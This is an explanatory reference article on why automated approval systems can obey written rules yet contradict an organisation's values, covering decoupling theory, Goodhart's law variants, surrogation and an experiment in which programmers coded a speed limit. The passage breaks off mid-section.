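# When automated approvals follow the rules and contradict the organisation's values

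## What is the gap between a written policy and an automated decision?

Many organisations let software approve or refuse routine cases, such as purchase orders, expense claims, new bank customers or applications for a benefit. The software compares a few recorded facts about each case with fixed criteria and approves the case if it meets them. The criteria come from a written policy, which the organisation wrote to serve something it values, such as safety or fair treatment. A case can meet every criterion and still lead to a result the organisation says it rejects. Such a case is a wrong approval, and it can happen without anyone breaking a rule. For example, Starling Bank's sanctions screen for years covered only a fraction of the names on the official list.

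### Four layers and an invented purchase

An automated decision has four layers, from what the organisation wants to what it gets. The stated value is what the organisation says it wants its decisions to achieve or avoid. The written policy is the document that sets out how staff or systems should decide. The automated check is the test that software applies to a case before approving it, refusing it or passing it to a person. The outcome is what happens as a result.

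Take an invented buyer, a hospital group that orders cotton uniforms and has promised in public to avoid forced labour.

| Layer | In the purchase |
|---|---|
| Stated value | The group will not buy goods made with forced labour. |
| Written policy | An order under £10,000 needs no review if the vendor is on the approved list and holds a valid labour-standards certificate for the factory that makes the goods. |
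| Automated check | The total is under £10,000, the vendor's number is on the list, and there is a certificate on file. |
| Outcome | The uniforms arrive. Somebody sewed them, under conditions that the buyer never saw. |

The certificate is a proxy criterion, a measurable feature that the buyer tests in place of the value, because software can check for a document but cannot observe working conditions.

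The layers can diverge in three ways: translation gap, proxy gap and drift. These terms were coined for this reference.

In a translation gap, the automated check tests less than the written policy requires, or tests something else. The hospital group's policy requires a valid certificate for the right factory, but its software checks only that there is a file in the vendor's record. One vendor's certificate expired fourteen months ago, but the file is still there, so the software approves an order for £8,200. A clerk following the policy would have stopped the order.

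Suppose the group fixes the software so that it reads the expiry date and the factory's address. The next order goes to a vendor whose certificate is genuine, current and for the right factory. The auditor who issued it inspected the building and the wage records but never asked how the workers got their jobs. Many of them are working off a debt to a recruiter who holds their passports. The software now applies the policy exactly as written, and the clerk would have approved the order too, but the uniforms were made with forced labour. This is a proxy gap between the stated value and the written policy, because the policy's criterion does not track the value.

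Drift occurs when a check that once fitted its purpose stops fitting over time because the cases, the system or its use has changed. When the group set up its check, every listed vendor sewed its garments in its own factory, so comparing the certificate with the address in the vendor's record was good enough. Three years later, a vendor sends half its sewing to a workshop in another country, but the certificate and address still match and the software has not changed. A change in the buyer's own habits can have the same effect. The £10,000 limit was meant to spare staff from reviewing the occasional small order, but the stores department later replaced one large yearly order with weekly ones, and nearly all of its spending fell under the limit.

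Drift may look exactly like a translation gap or a proxy gap when someone finds it. Unlike those gaps, it develops after launch, so a test on launch day would have found nothing wrong.

Similar distinctions came up in November 2024, when 78 people from government, universities and industry met to discuss accountable software. *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (Albiston, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) records that participants named errors in translating policy into code as one source of failure. They separately discussed invalid measurement, in which people measure something other than what they believe they are measuring. Participants also warned of "measurement creep", in which people use a measure for purposes it was never meant to serve. The report does not count failures, so it cannot show which fault is the most common.

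### Decoupling

Organisational researchers described this kind of gap long before software made the decisions. They call it decoupling, a lasting separation between formal policy, practice and results.

The idea goes back to Meyer and Rowan (1977), who proposed in *Institutionalized Organizations* that modern organisations have so much formal structure because it gives them legitimacy. This structure consists of departments, positions and programmes, linked by explicit goals and policies. Society comes to regard certain structures as the proper and rational way to do things, and an organisation that adopts them gains trust, resources and some protection from blame, whether or not the structures work. In one of their examples, a building needs a No Smoking sign to avoid a charge of negligence, even if nobody enforces it. Meyer and Rowan doubted the usual explanation, that formal structure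 coordinates the work, because earlier research had found rules that people often violated, decisions that nobody carried out and inspections too vague to coordinate much.

Structure of this kind often gets in the way of the work. General rules fit particular cases badly, and close inspection would only document the misfit. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations therefore keep the structure separate from the work. Managers delegate to professionals and leave goals vague. They monitor the type of activity rather than its result (hospitals "treat, not cure, patients"), and inspection becomes a ceremony. The arrangement holds because people inside and outside the organisation assume that everyone is acting in good faith. Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government bodies take credentials at face value. The uniform buyer's software does the same when it checks only that a certificate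 is on file.

Meyer and Rowan offered propositions for others to test. In *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, Westphal and Zajac (2001) later studied large US corporations. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, these firms were under outside pressure to show control over their managers, and many adopted programmes to buy back their own shares. Some carried out the programmes, while at others the actual spending did not match the formal plan.

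Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two kinds of decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, the older sense, an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out. In means-ends decoupling, the organisation carries out the policy, but the policy fails to achieve its goal. Bromley and Powell argue that means-ends decoupling has become more prevalent and more consequential because organisations face growing pressure to be accountable and transparent. As *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) summarises the argument, outsiders are now likely to see an unimplemented policy as a moral failure, where it might once have helped an organisation's standing. Organisations then put effort into monitoring activities whose link to the goal is unclear. Bromley and Powell expect these organisations to develop more complex internal structures, reform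 endlessly, and divert resources from their core goals. Their conclusions come from a review of existing research, so "more prevalent" is their reading of that literature and not a measured rate.

Bromley and Powell's two types of decoupling correspond fairly well to two of the gaps. A translation gap is policy-practice decoupling, because the policy exists on paper but the software that now carries out the practice does something else. A proxy gap is means-ends decoupling, because the practice follows the policy but does not achieve the goal. Drift matches neither type, since the distinction does not depend on when a separation began.

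*Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) discusses certificates like the one in the invented purchase, which belong to voluntary sustainability standards, the schemes behind labels on timber, fish, coffee and clothing. A shopper cannot tell from a piece of fruit whether the grower exploited anyone, and so has to rely on the label. Wijen calls such a field opaque because observers have trouble seeing what producers do, connecting policies with results, and measuring the results. The research he reviews is inconclusive about whether the standards work. Some studies report a positive effect, some a modest one, and others no correlation or a negative one.

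Wijen's main argument is that reducing one kind of decoupling tends to increase the other. Opacity makes it easy to adopt a standard in name only, so the people who run the standard write concrete, uniform rules and attach strong incentives to them. Such rules suit varied local conditions badly and leave producers little room to work towards the goal in their own way. At the hospital group, software that enforces every word of the certificate rule would close the translation gap but might widen the proxy gap, because vendors would put their effort into the certificate. Goodhart's law expresses the same worry more generally: a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. Wijen's argument is conceptual, and he thinks better design can reduce the conflict, for instance by encouraging adopters to make the standard's goals their own.

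Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, object to grouping the two types together because they come from different theories and need different remedies. They argue that policy-practice decoupling depends on trust and becomes damaging when outsiders start to monitor whether an organisation does what it has adopted, while a means-ends gap is a technical failing that calls for a more effective means. This seems right, and it is a good reason to keep the translation gap and the proxy gap apart, because an audit of the software against the policy would find the expired certificate but miss the confiscated passports.

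Their other, more awkward objection is that people often set their goals after seeing what means they have, so an "end" is not a fixed point to measure from. The hospital group might learn which certificates are on the market and gradually come to mean "certified" when it says "free of forced labour". The proxy gap would then appear to close, but the sewing workers would be no better off. The four-layer scheme works only as long as somebody keeps to the original meaning of the promise.

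### Rule-breaking and random error

The separation of policy from practice is often not a strategy, though the classic account of decoupling can make it sound like one. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressure separated the two in different ways and for different reasons. Where firms responded locally, without firm-wide coordination, the response could be intentional or could simply emerge. In software, the separation seems to be more often unintended. According to *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), programmers who built wrong rules into American public-benefit systems did so more often by mistake or inattention than deliberately.

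The gap differs from ordinary rule-breaking. *Inevitable violations?* (Catino, 2026) defines organisational deviance as "voluntary, intentional departures from formal rules" by members of an organisation, to the organisation's benefit. Nobody in the uniform purchases departs from a rule on purpose. The vendor filed its certificate, the clerk entered the order, and the software ran the test it had. A forged certificate would be fraud, which is a different problem. The distinction blurs once managers learn that the check is narrower than the policy and leave it alone to keep orders moving, since they are then choosing the departure.

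This gap also differs from random error. Suppose 40 of the group's 5,000 orders in a year go to vendors with expired certificates. Clerks who overlook one expired certificate in twenty will let about two of those orders through, and a second clerk checking the same orders would probably catch them. Software that checks only whether a file is present will let all 40 through, and running it again will give the same result.

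Court records show systematic faults. In *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, Gules-Guctas analysed 71 US federal and state court dockets in which people contested algorithm-based decisions about disability, unemployment and nutrition assistance. The decisions departed from the law when flawed data, poor design choices or the system's limits prevented statutory requirements from being translated correctly into computational logic. She concludes that these errors are neither isolated glitches nor purely technical problems. Dockets can show how systems fail, but not how often, because they contain only the disputes that reached a court. They probably also under-represent wrong approvals, because someone who benefits from an approval has no reason to sue over it.

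### Why automation matters

All three gaps can occur without a computer. A clerk can misread a policy, and a paper certificate can mislead a human reader just as easily. Automation changes how many decisions one fault affects and who is there to notice it.

Citron (2008) notes in *Technological Due Process* that supporters of automated decisions value their consistency, since a system interprets a rule the same way in every case. This is an advantage when the interpretation is right, but Citron also found that programmers routinely change the substance of a rule when they turn it into code. The changed rule then amounts to a new policy that nobody debated or approved, applied to a large number of people. A system's mistakes are also much easier to correct than the different misreadings of many clerks, because one correction to the code applies to every later case. Staff can also run past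 cases through the corrected check to see what the old one missed, which is known as a look-back review.

Fewer people also handle individual cases. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes large public agencies that used to rely on "street-level" officials, who dealt with clients one by one and had ample discretion. In some agencies, those officials had vanished, and system analysts and software designers had become the key actors. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) later drew the same contrast. Citron reports that Florida cut the workforce of its Department of Children and Family Services by 43 per cent after automating the administration of public benefits, and that Texas projected it could cut 60 per cent of its eligibility workers within two years. Florida's system recommended decisions, and the remaining eligibility workers finalised them.

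Meyer and Rowan's theory suggests that when staff leave, an organisation loses informal coordination. A decoupled organisation keeps running, in their view, because committed people make things work "backstage", often in ways the formal rules do not allow for. A purchasing clerk who had heard that a vendor was sending work abroad could telephone and ask, though no policy told her to. Software that approves the order on three criteria does not make such informal checks. How much is lost is harder to say, because the number of staff cut does not show how many odd cases they used to catch.

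## Why can a rule that is obeyed produce a result its authors reject?

Even if the hospital group closes its translation gap, so that its software applies the written policy word for word, some wrong approvals will remain. A rule sorts cases by features chosen in advance, and those features never match the rule's purpose exactly. And once approval depends on a feature, applicants and staff have a reason to produce it, which makes it a worse guide to the value it stood for.

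### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule settles in advance what is allowed, as a speed limit does, while a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves that to whoever judges the case. The hospital group's requirement for a valid certificate is a rule, but its promise to avoid forced labour works like a standard, because somebody has to decide in each case whether the labour was forced.

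Legal theorists call a rule over-inclusive when it covers cases its purpose gives no reason to cover, and under-inclusive when it misses cases it should cover. The certificate rule is over-inclusive because it stops the software from buying from a sewing cooperative whose members own the workshop but cannot afford the audit fee. It is also under-inclusive because it lets the software order from a certified factory full of indebted workers.

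Better drafting can reduce these errors but cannot eliminate them. The author writes the rule before the cases arrive and has to describe them by a few features, while the purpose may depend on any fact. If the group exempts worker-owned workshops, sooner or later one of them will hire its extra workers from the same recruiter who holds the passports. Staff could set the rule aside whenever it fails to serve its purpose, but they would then have to judge every case by the purpose itself, with all the work and disagreement that the rule was meant to spare them.

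### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The gap between a rule and its purpose can also grow as people use the rule. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

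*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. Its basic model closely resembles an automated approval. A regulator has a goal but cannot observe it directly, so it permits every case whose score on some proxy reaches a threshold.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting high scores also selects lucky noise. Suppose a foundation approves grant applications that score 80 or more, and the average score is 50. If half the variation in scores comes from real quality and half from chance, such as which reviewer read the file, and both follow a bell curve, then an application that scores 80 deserves about 65 on average. This happens even though nobody cheated and the scores are right on average across all applications. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this effect.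 *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of decision-making agents, calls it the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. Both claims are true, because the foundation can mark every 80 down to 65 but still cannot tell which applications were lucky.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes cases outside the range where anyone has observed the link between proxy and goal. Sometimes the observed pattern was only an approximation. A buyer's records might cover uniforms priced between £9 and £12, and within that range cheaper factories treated their workers no worse than more expensive ones. If the software then favours the lowest quote, the buyer will start to receive offers at £4. The records contain no uniforms at that price to learn from, and it may leave too little for wages. In other cases, the relationship changes at some point. Delivery in three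 weeks may be a sign of a well-run factory, while delivery in one week may mean that the factory has passed the work to somebody else. *Embedded Agency* warns that extremal Goodhart is harder to foresee than regressional Goodhart because the change is abrupt.

In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own action breaks the link between a measure and the goal it stands for. Suppose a buyer notices that vendors with a written labour policy have fewer violations, largely because well-managed firms tend to write such policies and treat people decently. The buyer then requires a written policy from every vendor and sends out a template. Within a month every vendor has a policy, but working conditions haven't changed, and the document no longer separates good vendors from bad. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen even to a regulator who fully understood the original relationship. In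 their example, someone uses wind-speed data to site windmills and builds so many that they change the wind.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another person whose aims differ from the organisation's. An applicant who knows the threshold can arrange the case to win approval, for example by splitting one large purchase into several small ones. A regulator can also create the problem by rewarding the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after the possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. If a bank pays its sales staff for each new customer who passes the identity check, the staff may coach customers on how to answer.

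A blog post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, criticises the classification, arguing that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional kind does not resemble anything in the original law. The second criticism seems historically fair, since scores contain noise before anybody applies pressure. The categories are still useful in practice because they call for different repairs. The foundation can discount its scores for noise, but that would not stop a vendor who has learned which document to file. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the four kinds often occur together, so one faulty check may need several repairs.

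### A thousand applications

In an invented example of the adversarial kind, an organisation receives 1,000 applications, 20 of which contradict its stated value. Its check passes 95 per cent of the 980 good applications and 40 per cent of the 20 bad ones. The bad applicants later learn what the software tests for, and 90 per cent of them then pass, though nothing else has changed.

| | Before applicants learn the check | After |
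|---|---|---|
| Good applications approved | 931 of 980 | 931 of 980 |
| Bad applications approved | 8 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Total approvals | 939 | 949 |
| Wrong approvals as a share of all approvals | 0.85% | 1.9% |
| Approvals that comply with the rule | 100% | 100% |

If the organisation had no check and approved everybody, 2 per cent of its approvals would be wrong. The check at first cuts that figure by more than half, but later hardly changes it. A bad application used to be 42 per cent as likely to pass as a good one and is now 95 per cent as likely, so passing is almost no evidence that an application is good. The organisation refuses 49 good applications throughout, and by the end it refuses only two bad ones.

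None of this shows up in a compliance report. Every approval met the criteria before and after, and if an auditor ran the 949 approved cases through the same software, all of them would pass. The approval rate has risen slightly, from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent, which a manager could take as a sign that applicants have become better at filling in the form.

### What happens when the pass mark rises

An organisation worried about wrong approvals may raise the pass mark. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out mathematically when this helps, when it is useless and when it does harm.

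El-Mhamdi and Hoang start with a large set of candidates, such as vendors or grant applications. Each candidate has a true value, the goal *G*, which nobody can observe, and a score, the measure *M* = *G* + ξ, where ξ is the discrepancy between them. Over the whole set, the score and the true value rise and fall together. The organisation then keeps only the candidates with the highest scores, say the top 1 per cent, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang ask whether *M* and *G* are still correlated among those that remain. They call it a weak Goodhart's law if the correlation has dropped to about zero, which makes further selection useless, and a strong Goodhart's law if it has turned negative, which makes further selection harmful.

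The answer depends on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how quickly large discrepancies become rare. People's heights have a thin tail, since nobody is three times as tall as the average, while wealth has a thick tail because a few people are thousands of times richer than most.

To see why the tail matters, suppose that true value runs from 0 for a worthless candidate to 1 for a perfect one, and that the pass mark is 10. Nobody can pass on merit alone. The worthless candidate needs an error of at least 10, and the perfect candidate needs one of at least 9. The result then depends on how far the error exceeds the minimum needed, on average, when it is large enough for the candidate to pass.

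If errors follow an exponential distribution, which has a fairly thin tail, candidates who pass exceed the pass mark by the same average amount, however large an error they needed to reach it. Good and bad candidates who pass then have the same average score, and a higher score is no evidence of higher true value. Raising the pass mark further neither helps nor does damage.

If errors follow a power law, which has a thick tail, the overshoot grows in proportion to the error needed. With a decay exponent of 3.5, a value that El-Mhamdi and Hoang use in their graphs, the average overshoot is the needed error divided by 1.5. At a pass mark of 10, the worthless candidate overshoots by an average of 6.7 and scores 16.7, while the perfect candidate overshoots by 6 and scores 16. Among those who pass, the worse candidates therefore have higher scores on average. As the pass mark rises from a low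 level, the average true value of those who pass first increases, then drops sharply, and finally returns to what it would be with no selection. At a pass mark of 1,000, a one-point advantage in merit makes practically no difference to who passes.

Other combinations give better results. When both the true value and the measure's error follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the correlation shrinks extremely slowly as selection gets stricter, and the average true value keeps rising. When both have thick tails, the result depends on which tail is thicker. If the true value has the thicker tail, an extreme score nearly always reflects real merit, and the measure gets better as selection gets stricter.

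El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rule of thumb for how selective an organisation can safely be when errors have a thick tail. If ρ is the correlation between measure and goal over all candidates, selection can backfire once the organisation keeps a smaller share than about √(1/ρ² − 1). The limit is roughly the top half at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14 per cent at 0.99. Choosing the top 1 per cent safely takes a correlation of about 0.99995. The rule comes from cases where true value has an upper limit. In one calculation where true value also had a tail, though a thinner one than the errors had, selection backfired only when the share kept was as small as about one in four million.

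This danger is therefore remote for most automated approvals. A check that passes 939 applications out of 1,000 does not select only extreme cases, and a test for a certificate does not score applicants on a scale. The result matters more to organisations that rank candidates and take a few from the top, such as a buyer choosing one bid out of 200.

All of these cases assume that the size of the error doesn't depend on the true value, which is doubtful where people have something to gain. A factory with terrible conditions has more reason than a decent one to make its paperwork look good. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an extreme example in which the errors have their thickest tail where true value is lowest. Although the average error is zero at every level of true value, the average true value of those who pass falls without limit as the pass mark rises.

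Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence more systematically. They first took a goal and a discrepancy that are normally distributed and may be correlated. As long as the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the average true value of the top scorers keeps rising as the cutoff score rises, even though the correlation between score and goal within that group still fades to zero and the score no longer ranks its members by true value. They call this the benign case.

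They also give the rate of improvement. Let *a* be the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the discrepancy, and *c* the covariance between them. For a high pass mark *m*, the average goal among those who pass is about *m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*). If *a* is 4 and *b* is 1, the average is about 0.8*m* when *c* is 0. It falls to about 0.71*m* when *c* is 1, because good candidates then also tend to have inflated scores, so merit makes up less of a high score. It rises to about *m* when *c* is −1.

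In the later paper's other example, the discrepancy has a thick tail and tends to be largest where the true value is smallest. As the pass mark rises, the average true value falls towards its minimum, and it falls faster when the tail is thinner, which is the opposite of what the earlier paper would suggest. The result therefore depends on which candidates get the large errors as well as on how thick the tail is. The two papers also use their terms differently. In the later one, "weak" means that the average true value stays below its maximum, and "strong" means that it falls to its minimum.

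These results are hard to apply because the goal and the discrepancy are both unknown, as Majka and El-Mhamdi acknowledge. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can tell in advance at what point optimising a proxy becomes harmful. They are writing about training general-purpose AI, where they fear the damage would be irreversible. A purchasing department is better placed because it can investigate some of the cases it approved and compare the results with the scores, but a small sample will seldom include the rare, very large errors that make up the tail.

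### Effort and attention

A proxy also changes how people spend their time. Economists study this as a multitask problem, in which one person has several tasks but the employer can measure only some of them. Suppose a vendor's factory manager has ten hours a week for labour matters and can spend them preparing documents for the auditor or finding out how the recruiter treats new workers. If only the certificate brings in orders, each hour spent on the recruiter takes an hour away from work that earns the factory money. When the buyer doubles the rewards for certified vendors, the manager moves even more hours to the documents.

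The manager in this example need not be dishonest or even indifferent. Both tasks are legitimate, and the documents may do some good. But when the two tasks compete for the same hours, a stronger reward for the measured one discourages work on the unmeasured one. An employer who cares a great deal about the unmeasured task may therefore do better to reward the measured one only weakly, or to pay a fixed wage. The problem largely disappears when the tasks help each other. If preparing for the audit meant interviewing the workers about their recruitment, the manager would do both at once.

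The same thing happens inside the approving organisation. A purchasing team whose managers count orders processed per day has no time to call about an odd delivery address. In some law firms, partners' pay depends on the hours they bill, which gives them a reason to keep work that colleagues might do better.

In the multitask account, people know the difference between the measure and the goal and respond sensibly to their pay. Other research suggests that they may lose sight of the difference. Accounting researchers use the term surrogation for when a manager treats the measure as the goal itself instead of a rough stand-in for it. *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) reports two experiments on how pay affects surrogation. As predicted, it was strongest among managers whose pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal, and weaker where pay depended on several measures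 of the same goal. When several imperfect measures sometimes disagree, people probably find it easier to remember that none of them is the goal.

Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, followed this up with 80 people recruited online to stand in for managers. Each read a short business case and made decisions. Akinyele randomly assigned them to one of four groups, which combined either fixed or performance-based pay with a company culture that stressed either control or flexibility. Everyone received $2.50 for taking part and could earn up to $9.00 more, depending on their group and their decisions. People on performance pay surrogated significantly more than people on fixed pay. Akinyele had also expected more surrogation under the control-minded culture, because people would focus more on the metrics, but found no difference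 between the two cultures.

With about 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of culture, and reading a paragraph about a fictional company is a weak substitute for working in a real one. The effect of pay is more believable because it agrees with the earlier experiments, though pay may not be necessary for surrogation. The abstract of a later experiment, *Surrogation*, reports that managers surrogate when a measure is merely present, with no money attached to it. It also reports support for the idea that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the goal separate. Giving managers a say in the strategy seems to help. Akinyele describes a second study by Choi and colleagues in which managers who helped choose the strategy were less prone to surrogation, while joining the discussion without a part in the decision did not clearly help.

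Surrogation matters for automated approvals mostly because it affects the people who might otherwise notice a wrong approval. Akinyele gives the example of auditors who have to follow a set audit programme and come to regard completing it as a good audit, although the programme is only the minimum. A purchasing manager who regards the certificate the same way would have no reason to look more closely at the indebted workers' factory. Haack and Schoeneborn describe the same change when they warn that organisations adjust their goals to fit their means, and these experiments suggest how it might happen in an individual.

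### When a proxy is good enough

Organisations have good reasons to use narrow rules. A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because the author has to think through the cases in advance, but that work is done once and makes every later decision easier. That suits approvals, which tend to be numerous and alike. Rules are also predictable, so a small vendor can find out before bidding whether it qualifies. And narrow rules are hard to bend. A clerk with authority to weigh everything can use it to help a friend or turn away somebody he dislikes, which is harder to do when the only test is whether the vendor has a certificate.

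Critics of metrics mostly accept this. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* defends measurement against what it regards as an intellectual backlash, but the critic it quotes, historian Jerry Muller, says the problem is "not metrics, but metric fixation". Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, also calls metrics useful, but says that applying them naively distorts systems and undermines the original goal. The practical disagreement is about which proxies an organisation can safely rely on.

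The safest proxies measure something very close to the value itself. A fire inspector who presses the test button and hears the alarm has learned nearly everything the rule is meant to establish, and the easiest way to pass the test is to have a working alarm. A certificate about recruitment practices is weaker because it is only indirect evidence of how recruiters behave, and there are easier ways to get one than by treating workers well. A proxy can also be adequate if faking it takes more money or effort than the approval is worth, or if few applicants have any reason to try.

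Even a fairly inaccurate proxy can be good enough if mistakes do little damage. Suppose that in the thousand-application example a person could review each approved case for £15 and would catch every wrong one. Before applicants learn the check, reviewing 939 approvals costs £14,085 and catches 8 bad cases, or about £1,760 per bad case. Afterwards, reviewing 949 approvals costs £14,235 and catches 18, or about £790 per bad case. If a wrong approval does £1,000 of damage, the organisation is right to rely on the software only until applicants learn the check, even though neither the rule nor the software changes.

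An organisation can reasonably estimate that damage for an expense claim. The damage from forced labour is much harder to estimate, because most of it falls on people outside the organisation and does not appear in its accounts. A buyer that counts only its own losses will therefore accept a weaker proxy than its public promise requires.

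## What is lost when a written rule becomes a machine check?

A weak proxy is a fault in the policy itself, but more can be lost when someone turns the policy into software. Written rules leave gaps, which a clerk fills case by case, barely noticing, while a programmer has to fill them once, in advance, for every case. Citron found that programmers routinely change the substance of rules, and following one short policy from paper to code makes this easier to understand.

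### Five decisions in two sentences

Suppose an employer's expense policy reads: "Staff working away from home may claim the reasonable cost of an evening meal. A manager must approve any meal over £40." The employer wants software to pay the smaller claims without a manager's approval. Whoever writes the code, whether a programmer or a language model, must make at least five decisions that the policy doesn't fully settle.

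The expenses system doesn't record whether somebody was working away from home. The travel system does record hotel bookings, so the programmer makes the software look for a booking on the date of the meal. An engineer who stayed with her sister to save the company money can no longer claim her dinner, while a colleague who booked a hotel, finished early and went home can. Checking for hotel bookings has changed who qualifies, though the programmer probably chose them only because the data already existed.

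Even the £40 limit, which the policy gives as a number, leaves the programmer to decide whether the total includes the tip, which day's exchange rate applies to a dinner in Oslo, and whether to stop a claim for £40.20. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar tolerance in red-light cameras, which often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds after the light changes. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels between 1.3 and 2.7 metres in that time. A driver who enters the junction during the grace period has gone through a red light but gets no ticket, because somebody set the camera to allow it.

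"Reasonable" is harder, because it is a standard and the software needs a rule. The easiest solution is to treat every meal up to £40 as reasonable. Whoever wrote the policy probably meant £40 as the point at which a manager should take a look, not as the price of a reasonable dinner. A clerk might once have questioned a £38 claim for a burger and a lot of beer before paying it, but the software would approve it because the word "reasonable" has no effect there. The programmer could set a different limit for each city, or send every claim that includes alcohol to a person, but either change would also be a new policy.

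Then the programmer has to decide what counts as one meal. If an employee pays £30 for dinner and another £25 at the restaurant's bar, each receipt is under the limit but the total is over it. Software that tests each receipt approves both claims, while software that tests each person's spending per evening stops them. The results are reversed when four colleagues put £120 on one card, because the receipt is over the limit but each person's meal is under it. The hospital group's weekly uniform orders went unreviewed in a similar way.

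Finally, some claims will arrive incomplete. A photographed receipt may be too faded for the software to read the total. A clerk would have asked the employee about it, but the software has to refuse the claim, pay it or pass it to a person. If the programmer forgets to choose, the result depends on how the system stores a blank. If it stores zero, which is under £40, the software pays whatever amount the employee typed in. If this happens to 3 per cent of 10,000 claims a year, the employer pays 300 claims without checking the price.

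If each step has only two defensible options, these two sentences could become 32 different checks, which would pay different people. The programmer may not realise that these choices are policy. Albiston and colleagues report that many compliance faults in software arise because developers are unaware of their obligations or confused about them. They also attribute faults to people seeing compliance as a purely legal matter rather than an engineering one. The lawyers are unlikely to read the line of code that handles a blank field.

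### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

Even a very simple rule can be read in different ways. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti showed this in a 2013 experiment, reported in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, in which they asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of a speed limit.

*Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, explains that speeding is a strict liability offence, meaning that a driver is liable whatever she knew or intended. This makes speeding look like an ideal offence to automate, because a program apparently needs only to compare the car's speed with the limit.

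The researchers collected speed data from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius during an hour-long commute and prepared a second dataset with realistic speed limits. Each programmer, working alone, wrote a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), which quotes the paper at length, the programmers were third-year computer science students at the US military academy at West Point and had two weeks to finish. The researchers told one group to implement the letter of the law and another to implement its intent. They gave a third group a carefully written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had reviewed for accuracy, and a spoken briefing on it.

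Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), which covers the presentation by Shay and colleagues, reports that the programs issued different numbers of tickets from the same data. Some programs, especially from the letter-of-the-law group, issued far more tickets than a police officer probably would have. Shay and colleagues attribute the variation to assumptions and legal interpretations that the programmers had to make. The programmers had to decide whether to tolerate minor infractions, as most American police officers do up to 5 or 10 miles an hour over the limit. They also had to decide whether to count a long run of readings above the limit as one offence or many.

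An invented drive shows how much these two decisions matter. A car's computer records the speed once a second on a road with a 50 mph limit. The driver travels at 53 for 90 seconds, slows to 50 for two seconds and then travels at 58 for a minute. Later she travels at 52 for 40 seconds, and for the rest of the journey she stays at or below 50.

| How the program counts offences | Tickets |
|---|---|
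| Each reading above 50 | 190 |
| Each unbroken stretch above 50 | 3 |
| The same, but a pause of under ten seconds does not start a new offence | 2 |
| Each unbroken stretch more than 5 mph over the limit | 1 |
| Each unbroken stretch more than 10 mph over the limit | 0 |

None of these programs contains a bug, and a programmer could defend each one by citing the text of the law or the way police usually apply it. In the first program, the number of tickets also depends on how often the car's computer takes a reading. At ten readings a second, the same drive would lead to 1,900 tickets under the same law.

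Afterwards, the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. Robohub reports that all but one said no, and she said yes only if she could build in an exception for herself. This may be ordinary self-interest, since few people want automatic fines, but we would also expect this answer from people who believed their programs were stricter than any sensible police force.

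The experiment measured how much room the rule leaves for interpretation, not how often working systems get a rule wrong. The programmers were students working from one recorded drive, and a professional team could have asked the traffic authority what it wanted. Shay and colleagues warn against outsourcing such work, because details that seem minor can make a huge difference and need a decision from someone with the authority to make rules.

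NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, collected data on American speed-camera programmes and found that laws and technology varied greatly between states and agencies, apparently with large effects on how the programmes ran. About 63 per cent of respondents did not know of the federal guidelines, although their programmes followed the guidelines on many points. The variation comes partly from legislatures passing different laws, so we can't tell from it how much the programmers added.

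### Recognising a feature and judging a violation

In the speeding experiment, the car's computer supplied the facts. For many other checks, somebody first has to recognise the facts, such as whether a photograph shows a blocked fire exit or a comment contains obscene language. In one seemingly sensible design, people, or a model trained on their answers, identify the features, and software then applies the rule, for example that a comment containing obscene language is a violation.

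Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this gives the same result as asking people directly if something breaks the rule. They invented four codes: a dress code for an office or school, a school meal policy, an apartment building's dog rules, and a comment policy for an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. The researchers avoided features that required specialist knowledge or a judgement about somebody's intentions.

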